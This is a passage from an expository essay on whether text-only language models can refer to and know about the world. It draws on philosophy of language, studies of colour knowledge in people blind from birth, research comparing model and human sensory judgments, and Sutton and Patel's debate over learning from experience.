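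Russell held that even someone looking at a table is acquainted only with colours, shapes and other sensory appearances, and knows the table itself by description, as whatever causes them. The woman who read about Lisbon on the train likewise knows its castle by description. She can understand the guidebook because she is acquainted with the look of stone and hills. A text-only model has no acquaintance with such appearances, so on Russell's theory its descriptions would have little to build on, except perhaps abstract relations, which he thought we can also be acquainted with.

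People also rely on testimony, meaning what others tell them, even to know their own date of birth. Hume held that we are justified in believing reports only because we have found that reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid later held that we are entitled to trust what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. C. A. J. Coady (1992) argued against Hume that nobody has personally checked more than a tiny fraction of the reports they rely on.

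If Hume is right, a text-only model is at a disadvantage, because it can check reports only against other reports. Such checks are still useful if the reports are independent. Suppose two writers each give the right date for a battle 80% of the time, and otherwise pick at random from nine wrong dates. Both give the right date with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and the same wrong date with probability 9 × (0.2/9)², or about 0.004, so when they agree, they are right about 99% of the time. If one copied from the other, they are right only 80% of the time. A model with enough text may be able to detect copying, but a mistake that everyone shares would be much harder to find.

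Reid's view is more favourable to models, but it concerns a hearer who understands a report and believes it. Pretraining doesn't obviously produce belief, because it rewards a network for predicting false statements, such as those on a flat-earth forum, as well as true ones. Chalmers is cautious even about his thinker/talker. He says that if someone tells it "I am conscious", it can know that it has received those words, but whether it also knows that someone is conscious depends on which theory of testimony is right. A model may still pass on knowledge that it doesn't have itself. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a teacher who doesn't believe in evolution but teaches it accurately from good sources. Her pupils seem to learn that evolution happened, although she doesn't know it herself.

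### Borrowing a reference

Testimony can inform a model about Obama only if the name "Obama" in its text refers to him. Russell's approach suggests that users of a name must have a description that picks out its bearer. Saul Kripke argued that they don't need one in his 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* (Wheeler 2025) retells his example of someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb. That person still refers to Einstein, even though the belief is false. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains Kripke's alternative, in which someone first names a person or thing, and others pick up the name in conversation and pass it on. Later speakers refer to the original bearer because of this chain, whatever they believe.

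Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words that name kinds of things. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" referred to elms because other English speakers could tell them apart. He also imagined Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. People there who say "water" are talking about XYZ. Chalmers applies this to two physically identical thinker/talkers, one on each planet. The one on Earth would refer to H₂O and the other to XYZ, even though neither has ever sensed a liquid. If that is right, the third premise of the grounding argument is false, because other people's senses can connect a learner's words to the world.

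Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen used this tradition in *Do Language Models Refer?* (2024) to argue that models might refer to things too. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that the question on this approach is whether models belong to our speech community. Ostertag (2025) objects in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history does not generally determine what it refers to, so a model's link with that history is not enough for the model to refer.

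Kripke said that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from, a condition that models may not meet. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to her pet aardvark, she has started a new chain. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that models have no intentions but argues that they can refer anyway. He says that people use names automatically most of the time, without intending to follow anyone, and that once a speaker has learned a name, she only needs to have no intention of using it differently. Something must still ensure continuity when the name is first learned. Training does this for models, as an intention does for people, because developers build models to use words as the texts use them. Koch adds that this is true of current models, but an engineer could train one to misuse names. His conclusion is about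 what the words refer to, not what a model means by them.

Wheeler replies that training uses the texts as data on word sequences, not as statements about anyone, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the philosophers meant. But the number of "and"s would hardly change if the books were about something else, whereas what a model writes after "Obama was born in" depends on what people wrote, which depended on where he was born. Wheeler could still say that a chain of names needs more than this dependence. He thinks a model's names do refer, but he attributes this to its designers, who meant it to produce true answers, just as a thermostat's display states the temperature because someone designed it to.

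Others hold that nothing can replace the speaker's intentions as a source of meaning. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends this view and denies that deferring to other people's usage could substitute for those intentions, but accepts that readers can gain knowledge from what models write. Pepp takes a middle position in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, arguing that words can get meaning from the speaker's beliefs and intentions, and also from the language itself, whatever the speaker intends. Human speech has both kinds of meaning and a model's output has only the second, which Pepp argues is still real meaning.

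In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that models avoid the grounding problem rather than solve it, because they use content that people have already grounded. In their formal scheme, people, unlike models, have a direct link to the world through experience. The scheme also treats a model's output as a string of tokens until a user interprets it. This is a substantial assumption, since Koch and Pepp would say that the words already have a meaning, which the user can get right or wrong.

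### New sentences and new names

A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the page fell into the machine by accident. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative reference because it depends on the author's original words. They ask whether all reference in a model's output could be derivative. If so, models could be tools for passing on what people have written, like libraries, without having beliefs or intentions.

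New sentences seem to be a problem for this view, since there is no original to copy. Lederman and Mahowald compare language models with a program that picks single words at random from its texts. Each word is a copy and refers to what the original referred to, but if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence is a fluke and means nothing as a whole. A language model's sentences are not flukes, because they are intelligible as a result of the intelligible text it learned from. If it had learned from gibberish, it would produce gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model's new sentences, including false ones, can inherit their meaning too.

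Newly coined names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and state facts about that person under an invented name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever used it for him, so the model had no chain of earlier uses to join.

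Human intentions might give the model's words meaning in other ways. The designers may have intended the words to refer, as Wheeler suggests. But suppose one team builds a model to measure the probability of sentences and another builds an identical one as a chatbot. It would be strange if only the chatbot's text had meaning. The user may intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the story, but the same request might come from a program that generates requests at random. Readers can interpret the text, but they can also interpret marks the wind has made in sand. Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation may be that the model itself intends the name to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well, would count this as evidence of real intentions.

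The Marion Starlight case can be explained less ambitiously. Koch notes that a model could introduce a name through a description, and the descriptions of Marion Starlight use words whose references the model could have borrowed. This explanation fits Lederman and Mahowald's second example less easily. In that example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then describes it using those names. No writer ever referred to that picture, but the model doesn't need anyone else's contact with it, because the picture is made of text and is already in the model's input.

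## What text alone teaches about the sensed world

A text-only model might refer to tomatoes by borrowing other people's words and still know little about what tomatoes look like. How much it can know depends on how much people's words convey about what they see, hear and taste. Locke thought words conveyed almost nothing about colour to someone who couldn't see. He argued that a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow and still take "yellow" to mean the way their petals feel. Psychologists have since studied people blind from birth, who can learn about colour only from what others say and by reasoning from it.

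### What people born blind know about animals

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave the same tasks to 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. In one task, participants sorted cards bearing the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated what share of each group had put them in the same pile, and correlated the two groups' results. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. When sorting by colour, sighted people consistently put polar bears with sheep and swans, and pigs with flamingos, but the blind group's piles showed no such pattern.

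The blind participants also knew a good deal about size. Fifteen of the 20 judged elephants bigger than rhinos, compared with 19 of the 20 sighted people. Both groups ranked elephants and giraffes above kangaroos and lions, but only the sighted group reliably made the finer distinction of putting giraffes above elephants.

Blind and sighted people agreed least about colour, the feature that sighted people find easiest to put into words. Kim and colleagues measured this ease by asking sighted people to label their piles and scoring how brief and uniform the labels were, from 0 to 1. Colour scored 0.47, texture 0.17 and shape 0.11. This counts against the obvious explanation that blind people remember what sighted people tell them, because they should then do best where description is easiest.

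Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds can work out that they have feathers and wings. When asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or a giraffe has the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, but 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Between 30% and 50% of the blind group thought that elephants, rhinos and hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. They were also more likely than sighted participants to say, correctly, that sharks have scales, which are so fine that sighted people usually miss them. This reasoning fails for colour because white animals, for example, have little else in common.

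However, people may rarely mention a feature even if it is easy to describe. Few bother to say that a polar bear is white, for example. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence that animal colours come up less in conversation than shapes, but they didn't measure this. They also couldn't rule out Locke's explanation that blind people have felt round and long things with their hands, so descriptions of shape remind them of something they have sensed. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a more recent study, offers this idea some support. Blind people in the study gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too big to handle, but not for objects that people can pick up and use.

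### Knowing why things have their colours

Kim, Bedny and two colleagues then studied colour alone, as Barratt (2021) describes in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*. They asked 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people about 54 objects. Only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, whereas almost all the sighted ones did. But both groups thought that two strawberries or two stop signs would probably have the same colour, and that two books probably wouldn't. They also made similar judgments about invented objects, such as a green gem and a yellow household gadget from an imaginary island. If one gem was green, they expected the next to be green too, but they were less sure that another gadget would be yellow.

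Both groups could also explain colours. According to Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, all the sighted participants said that polar bears are white to blend in with the snow, while quite a few blind participants said that they are black to absorb heat. The second answer gets the colour wrong, but its reasoning about what colour does is sensible. The blind participants were often unsure of the facts about colour but understood a great deal about it, whereas Locke expected blind people to know isolated facts without any understanding.

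Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours 60 manufactured objects were likely to have. Having several colours serves a purpose for half of the objects, such as a book of fairy tales, but not for the rest, such as an instruction manual. On average, a blind participant's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted comparison group, not far below the 0.72 for other sighted participants. To explain their estimates, sighted people often cited books they owned, while blind people reasoned, for instance, that colours attract children's attention.

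Blind people also know how colours relate to one another. Earlier studies found that they judge red to be more like orange than like blue or green. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) reports that many of them associate red with heat and blue with cold, much as sighted people do. In these experiments they most often lacked particular facts, such as the colour of a banana, which one sentence can supply. The gap between what blind and sighted people know is therefore one of degree, though none of the experiments tested whether blind people know what yellow looks like, which is the kind of knowledge Mary lacked.

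### Two stores of colour knowledge in the brain

Blind and sighted people may draw on different knowledge even when they give the same answer. In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, Wang, Men and colleagues (2020) compared brain activity related to the colours of objects in sighted people and in people blind from birth or early life. The left dorsal anterior temporal lobe held information about these colours in both groups, but the visual cortex held it only in the sighted group. They infer that the brain has at least two forms of this knowledge, one derived from the senses and one from language and reasoning.

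Sighted people have the second form too, so it is not just a substitute that blind people develop. A sighted person who knows that roses are red seems to have learned it twice, once by seeing roses and once in roughly the way a language model might. But storing knowledge in two places in the brain doesn't necessarily mean that the person knows two different things, and both stores may support the same answers. Lu, Wang and Bi (2023) note in *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind* that how the two stores affect each other is still poorly understood.

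Blind adults are only a partial guide to what a text-only model could learn, because they can touch, hear, smell and taste, and they learned language from people who talked to them about things around them. To find out what text can teach a learner with none of these advantages, researchers need to study models.

### How to compare two sets of similarities

Researchers can't ask a simple language model what red looks like, but they can check whether it treats colour words as similar when people see the colours as similar. Suppose that people's judgments and a model's internal states give these similarities, on a scale from 0 to 1:

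| Pair | Similarity to the eye | Similarity in the model |
|---|---|---|
| red and orange | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| red and blue | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| orange and blue | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The numbers in the two columns needn't match, because only their order counts. There are three comparisons to make. In both columns, red and orange are more similar than red and blue, and also more similar than orange and blue. But to the eye red and blue are more similar than orange and blue, while in the model it is the other way round. A measure called Kendall's tau takes the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements and divides by the number of comparisons:

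tau = (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33

It is 1 if the two orders are the same, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) did this for 18 common colour words. In an earlier study, 51 people had named 330 colour samples. Averaging the samples that people called "red" gave red a position in a colour space, where distance corresponds to how different two colours look. For the models, two words counted as similar if the lists of numbers that a network computes for them were correlated.

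The researchers tested three language models that are tiny by present standards. When the words appeared in sentences from the web, the best layer of one model, BERT, reached a tau of 0.26, meaning that the two orders agreed on about 63% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, but it was rough. The models placed violet near purple and pink and far from olive, but did not consistently get the order right within such clusters. Counting which words occur within three words of each colour term gave a tau of 0.17, so some of the structure can be recovered from ordinary text without a language model.

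In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3, a text-only model, a few examples that paired colour words with the numerical codes computers use for colours, or direction words with positions in a small grid typed out as text. The largest version could then often place words that weren't in the examples. It could still do this when the researchers rotated the whole space, so it wasn't just repeating pairings from its training data. It did much worse when they paired words and positions at random. The model had apparently learned from text how the words in each set were related, and needed only a few examples to match them to colour codes or grid positions.

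### Six kinds of sensory judgment

With later models, researchers could simply ask for judgments. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli that they described in text, such as two frequencies or two colour codes. They then correlated the ratings with people's. The best results were:

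| Judgment | Best model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Spoken consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre (the character of an instrument's sound) | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

People's judgments of consonants vary so much that the average ratings from two halves of the group correlated at only 0.63, so the lower figures don't all reflect a failure of the models.

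The models also reproduced some oddities of human perception. Two notes an octave apart, where one has twice the frequency of the other, sound alike to Western listeners even though notes slightly closer together do not. The models' ratings had the same peak at exactly an octave. People's ratings of pitch and consonants were new, so the models can't have memorised them. When Marjieh and colleagues shifted the frequencies slightly so that they no longer matched standard tables of notes, the correlation for GPT-4 rose to 0.95.

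A model could nevertheless have learned about octaves from textbooks. When Marjieh and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to explain its ratings, its answers referred to frequency ratios for pitch and to where in the mouth speakers form consonants. Mary could likewise have predicted which colours people would find similar, because she had learned the science of vision. High correlations therefore show that text contains a lot of information about perception, but not that the model learned it from people's everyday descriptions of what they perceive.

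The language of the question also affected GPT-4's answers. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and when GPT-4 was asked in Russian to name colours, it divided the blues much as Russian speakers do. It was less reliable at naming colours than at judging their similarity. In English, "turquoise" was its most common answer for 46 of 330 colour samples, but people's most common answer for only 15.

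Individual colours and tones are a favourable case, because scientists have described them so thoroughly. Results for ordinary words are more mixed. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) compared people's and models' ratings of how strongly we experience what a word stands for through each sense. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came closer to people's ratings than GPT-3.5 did, though GPT-4o gave higher ratings than people for hearing, touch and sensations inside the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found a clearer gap in *Nature Human Behaviour*, using ratings of about 4,400 words. Models' ratings matched people's most closely for non-sensory features, such as how emotional a word is, less closely for sensory features, and least closely for how much a word involves using parts of the body such as the hands or feet.

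There are at least two possible reasons for this gap. People may seldom write down what their hands do when they tie a shoelace, in which case more text on the subject would help. Or some of what they know about it may be impossible to put into words. The ratings don't show which reason applies, because the model gives the wrong number in both cases. Even a model that rated "kick" correctly might not be able to perform the action.

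### Which colour is which

Suppose a model had learned perfectly how similar every pair of colours is, and that four hues are equally spaced around a circle in the order red, yellow, green and blue. If each hue swaps places with its opposite, red with green and yellow with blue, the distance between any two hues stays the same. The model therefore can't work out from the distances alone which point on the circle is red.

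Real colours are less symmetrical. The purest yellow is much lighter than the purest blue, for example, so a detailed enough map would rule out this swap. Text also provides names and examples, so a model that has read about tomatoes and fire engines won't confuse the word "red" with "green". But these facts only connect the word with objects and other words, and someone who saw tomatoes the way others see grass would also have learned to call them red. If such a person is possible, text can't settle how red looks, just as Mary's lectures couldn't. This fits Chalmers's concession that the concept of red may be partly sensory.

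### Whether models converge

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that the match between text and perception is part of a general trend. They argued that pictures and sentences are both effects of the same world, so as models get better at predicting either, they should come to represent that world in the same way. If they are right, the kind of data a model learns from matters less as models improve.

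To test this, they gave 1,000 pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours, the pictures a vision model treated as most similar, and measured what fraction of them a language model also picked out from the captions. The overlap was larger for better language models, but reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Unrelated models would overlap by about 0.01 by chance, so the agreement is real, but most of the neighbours still differ. The agreement may also be fairly coarse. In a varied set of pictures, a spaniel's nearest neighbours will mostly be other dogs, so two models can share neighbours even if they represent a spaniel's appearance differently.

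Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) object in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity measures rise with network size even when the networks aren't really converging. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Models trained on pictures and models trained on text still tended to place the same items near each other, but not at the same distances. Huh and colleagues themselves expect full convergence only where pictures and text carry the same information, and a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture.

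### What pictures add

If text contains most of what matters for answering questions in words, also training on pictures should make little difference to the answers. Marjieh and colleagues found some evidence of this. They treat GPT-4 as a model that learned from images as well as text. Its correlation with people on colour was 0.15 higher than the average of the other models, but its lead was about as large on pitch and taste, which suggests that better training on text was responsible. When GPT-4 was shown the colours, its correlation with people was 0.77, no better than the 0.79 it got from their names.

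It is also unclear whether GPT-4 learned how colourful objects are from text alone. When Hauptman and colleagues asked it to estimate this, its answers had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. The researchers describe the version they used as trained only on text, but a version that accepts only text may still have learned from pictures. Its explanations don't settle this, since it justified one answer by referring to the manuals "I've seen", a phrase it could have picked up from people's writing.

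Other studies did find a benefit from images. Xu and colleagues found that models that had learned from images agreed better with people about visual features. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, describes a 2018 model that could use both a large body of text and Google's images to predict which words people find similar. It did best when it relied mainly on images for concrete words and mainly on text for abstract ones.

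Comparing finished models is a weak test, because they differ in much more than whether they have seen pictures. *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas, 2024) instead compares small models trained with and without images. Images helped the models learn word meanings mostly when they had little text, and richer text sometimes cancelled out the advantage. A similar comparison for a model the size of GPT-6 Astra would be extremely expensive, because it would mean training a second model on the same text without the images. The results from small models suggest that images mainly reduce how much text a learner needs, which would matter far more to a child than to a model that has read trillions of words.

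## Experience as acting and meeting the consequences

A model can learn a good deal about colours and sounds from text and pictures without acting. Sutton thinks that acting and learning from the consequences separates animals from language models. David Silver, a former student of Sutton's who worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) with him. The paper defines experience as data that an agent, a learner that acts, generates by interacting with its environment. By this definition, experience is a kind of data distinguished by where it comes from. A footnote adds that experience and human data aren't exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience but people are part of that experience.

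Their paper is mainly a forecast about AI. Sutton makes the stronger claim, that learning from people's writing differs in kind from learning by acting, in interviews. His argument has several premises. Experience is a continuing stream of sensations, actions and rewards. Knowledge is about that stream, so a learner can test it by acting and seeing what happens. Imitating people supplies no goal, and without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say. A network whose weights no longer change is never surprised, so it can't learn from what happens to it. Finally, the world is too large for anyone to store in advance what a learner will need. If all this is true, a language model lacks something that more text can't provide.

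### Knowledge of the stream

Sutton told Patel that what a learner knows is which events follow which, and what will happen if it does a certain thing. He used chess to show how a learner can check such knowledge as it goes. Suppose a program puts its chance of winning at 50%, then takes a piece and raises the estimate to 70%. Temporal difference learning, a method Sutton invented, treats the change as an error in the first estimate:

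error = reward + new estimate − old estimate = 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2

With a step size of 0.1, the program raises its estimate for the earlier position from 0.5 to 0.52 and becomes more likely to make the capture in similar positions. It can do this before the game ends and without anyone telling it that the move was good.

It is less clear that all knowledge is about the learner's own stream. The Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, and knowing this helps someone predict what a history book will say, but the fact is about a battle, not books. Phenomenalist philosophers tried to translate every statement about objects into statements about what people would see and feel. Few philosophers now think they succeeded, partly because what someone would see also depends on the light, their eyes and other physical things.

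Read strictly, the premise also weakens Sutton's case. If an agent's knowledge of Lisbon is only about the sensations that follow its actions, then it is no more about the castle than a text-only model's knowledge is. A language model also receives a stream, made of tokens, and if its knowledge is merely about text, then a robot's is merely about sensor readings. Sutton's case would be stronger if he claimed only that acting lets a learner check its beliefs about the world. That claim is plausible and still leaves a contrast with pretraining.

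### Goals and right answers

Sutton says a language model learns what a person did in a given situation, with the implicit suggestion that it should do the same. When Patel proposed that the model's goal is to predict the next token, Sutton replied that this isn't a real goal, because predicting tokens doesn't influence them. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, whereas in pretraining the right token is whichever one somebody wrote, even if they wrote it on a flat-earth forum. Sutton is therefore correct that pretraining has a target but no standard of truth.

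In a longer reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that imitation is just reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. The model guesses a token and gets a reward based on how well it predicted the true one.

The mathematics partly supports him. Suppose a model picks a token at random according to its probabilities, and earns 1 if it matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. On average, the reinforcement learning rule then changes each weight by

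step size × p(true token) × (slope of log p(true token) with respect to that weight)

When a model is rewarded for guessing the next token correctly, the average change to the network is the pretraining change multiplied by the probability the model gave the true token. After "So long and thanks for", the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" 0.08. The average change would therefore be 44% as large as in pretraining if the next word is "all", and 8% as large if it is "that". At any one position, both methods push the network in the same direction, but guessing is slower, especially for unexpected words, because the model seldom guesses them. Over many positions, the methods favour different behaviour. If "all" follows these words 44% of the time and no other word is as common, a model rewarded for correct guesses does best by always guessing "all", whereas pretraining teaches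 it to give "all" a probability of 44%.

An episode of one token leaves out consequences, however, because the model's guesses in pretraining don't affect what comes next. A chess program's moves, by contrast, help determine which positions it will face. Patel has shown that the two methods share a learning rule, but Sutton's contrast is about where the inputs come from.

Patel also argues that imitation makes learning from consequences possible. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, and at each step one of ten available moves is right. A program choosing at random would succeed about once in 10^100 attempts, so in practice it would never receive a reward to learn from. If pretraining has raised its chance of choosing correctly to 95% at each step, about one attempt in 170 succeeds, and reinforcement learning can use those successes. AlphaZero could start without human games because it played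 against itself, and one side usually wins however badly both play. Its predecessor AlphaGo, which started from human games, was weaker than AlphaZero but still better than any person. Patel concludes that human data can be a useful starting point even if it later becomes unnecessary.

Sutton told Patel that a model without a standard of truth has no prior knowledge, because prior knowledge has to be a first guess about what is true. This seems too strict, since a habit of writing sensible proof steps helps a model find proofs however it acquired the habit. Sutton also warned that researchers who start from human knowledge have in practice become attached to it and lost to those who didn't. He softened his position in 2026, when he said in Sequoia's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed, a former student of Sutton's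 who co-founded the company Oak Lab with him, added that he has no objection to any amount of pretraining, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards.

Patel concedes in turn that rewards carry little information. A pass or a fail gives a model at most one bit, even if the attempt was tens of thousands of tokens long, while the single word "all" in the example carries about 1.2 bits. Animals clearly learn much more from what they do than whether it worked. Sutton explains this by arguing that they also learn to predict what they will observe next, and that this accounts for most of what they know about the world. The two sides are close on this point, because Sutton's ideal agent would learn mostly by predicting its next input, as a language model does in pretraining, except that the agent's own actions would have helped produce that input.

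The complaint about goals applies only to pretraining. A model that attempts programming problems and earns a reward when its program runs has a goal in Sutton's sense. Silver and Sutton's remaining objection is that many post-training rewards are human "prejudgement". An expert who scores a cake recipe by reading it is guessing how the cake will turn out, so a model trained on such scores can't discover a good recipe that experts would underrate. If someone bakes the cake and reports whether it tasted good, the reward measures a consequence, even though it comes from a person.

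### Whether children and animals imitate

Patel objected in the interview that children learn by copying. Sutton answered that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any example to follow, and that squirrels learn without going to school. He added that psychologists do not count imitation among the basic processes of animal learning.

The evidence on very young babies is divided. In 1977 the psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues reported that the 106 babies they followed through their first nine weeks didn't reliably copy any gesture, though Meltzoff disputes the analysis. So Sutton may well be right about the first few months.

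Older children do imitate, sometimes copying steps that serve no purpose. In a 2005 experiment, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed three- and four-year-olds and young chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box, and included some steps that did nothing. When the box was transparent, making it clear that these steps were useless, the chimpanzees mostly skipped them, while the children mostly copied them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has a theory of why copying is useful, which Patel described to Sutton. Someone in the Arctic has to make bait, find a seal and process the meat so that it isn't poisonous. Nobody could work all this out alone, so each generation copies its elders and makes small changes. Sutton agreed with this account but called it a small thing on top of trial and error.

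Other animals imitate too. A young zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises for weeks until its own song matches. Sutton's general claim about animals is therefore false, but the finch illustrates a narrower claim he makes with Javed, that an example of a result doesn't show the learner which movements produce it. A pupil who hears that the capital of France is Paris doesn't hear which muscles to move to say "Paris". Javed points out that if he moved his mouth and tongue exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out. The finch and the pupil must both find the right movements by trying.

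A language model learns from examples made of the same tokens it produces, whereas a child who imitates other people must also learn how its own body responds to its commands. Recordings of other people can't contain that information, so this is a good candidate for a difference in kind between learning from data and learning from experience. But it covers much less than Sutton's argument was meant to cover. For example, a child could have learned from a book that Paris is the capital of France.

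### Surprise and fixed weights

Sutton argues that a language model in use makes no real predictions, because it "will not be surprised by what happens next", and that an unexpected reply from a user doesn't change it. Patel responded that models do adjust within a conversation, for instance by abandoning an approach to a mathematics problem when it fails.

This is in-context learning, and it can involve action as well as reading. Suppose a model writes a program, runs it and gets an error message, although the examples in its input suggested the program would work. When it rewrites the program and tries again, it is changing what it does in response to the result of its own action. Silver and Sutton themselves count this as learning. In a footnote on reinforcement learning, they write that adaptation "may happen by any means", and give both weight changes and adaptation in context as examples.

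When the interviewer Sonya Huang raised in-context learning with Sutton in 2026, he answered, "Their weights never change." Javed argued that this matters because the model learned during training how to respond to different inputs, so new information in its input selects among responses it was already disposed to give. He contrasted this with people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. Their brains revise what they had learned when something that had been true for twenty years stops being true.

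Whether this is a difference in kind depends on what a network with fixed weights could do with enough memory. Silver and Sutton note that a language model able to add tokens to its own input can in principle carry out any algorithm. A learning rule is an algorithm, so a fixed network could run one in its input and store what it learned as text. Its fixed weights would limit how much it learned and how efficiently. That is a difference of degree by the test used for the photographs of apples, though a large one in practice because the input has limited room.

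Training on data doesn't require developers to stop changing the weights, either. Javed acknowledges that Cursor, which makes programming tools, updates some of its models from what users do. He thinks this is inefficient because the model learns from thousands of people at once and can't be taught by one of them. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), the journalist 张 summarises a September 2026 debate in which Charlie O'Neill, who works on model training, explained why small updates are difficult. After several hundred of them, models that learn from examples begin to lose earlier abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it preserves more but adds little new knowledge.

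Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His remedy gives every weight its own step size, so that most weights hardly change when the network trains on a new example, and regularly adds new units with random weights so that the network can keep learning. Even if this works, it will be a better way of changing a network's weights, which an engineer could use on either stored text or a robot's sensor readings.

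### A world too large to store

Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. A learner's knowledge must therefore be approximate, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the learner is in. For example, a new employee becomes useful by learning what her clients like and how her company works, which nobody could have taught her beforehand.

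For this reason Sutton thinks it is "a big mistake" to make up for a shortage of human text with synthetic data, or examples that a program generates. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. To generate suitable data, someone would first have to know how the drone should fly, whereas the drone could find out by flying. Huang objected that some companies train self-driving cars mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers have to keep comparing the simulation with real roads and correcting it, and that it would be better for the learner to do this itself.

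The premise that no collection of data contains everything a learner might need is surely true, but it doesn't follow that there is something no collection could contain. Similarly, the fact that no library holds every book doesn't show that some book can't be held in a library. Once somebody knows what a client likes, they can write it down, and a model can read it. The argument gives a good reason to keep learning and to collect information where it is needed, but this concerns when and where the learner gets its data.

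The effects of a learner's own actions are harder to record in advance, because they depend on its body and abilities. But Sutton expects that engineers will copy a machine that has already learned, so future machines won't each have to start from scratch. The copy would know how its motors respond without having moved them. If that is possible, this knowledge still has to come from interaction, but not necessarily the learner's own.

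The same distinction applies to Silver and Sutton's argument from the history of science. They suggest that an AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved past each view by making hypotheses and running experiments. Patel argues similarly, on Sutton's behalf, that a language model trained on the texts of 1900 couldn't have come up with relativity. But Einstein ran no experiments for his 1905 paper on relativity. He worked from theories and results that others had published. Science needs people who interact with the world, but a scientist can make a discovery using other people's observations.

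### The mathematics of 2026

In 2025 Silver and Sutton wrote that the knowledge available from human data in mathematics, programming and science was "rapidly approaching a limit". They said that new theorems lie beyond what existing human data can capture. Mathematics offers an unusually clear test because a computer can check a proof that no one has seen before.

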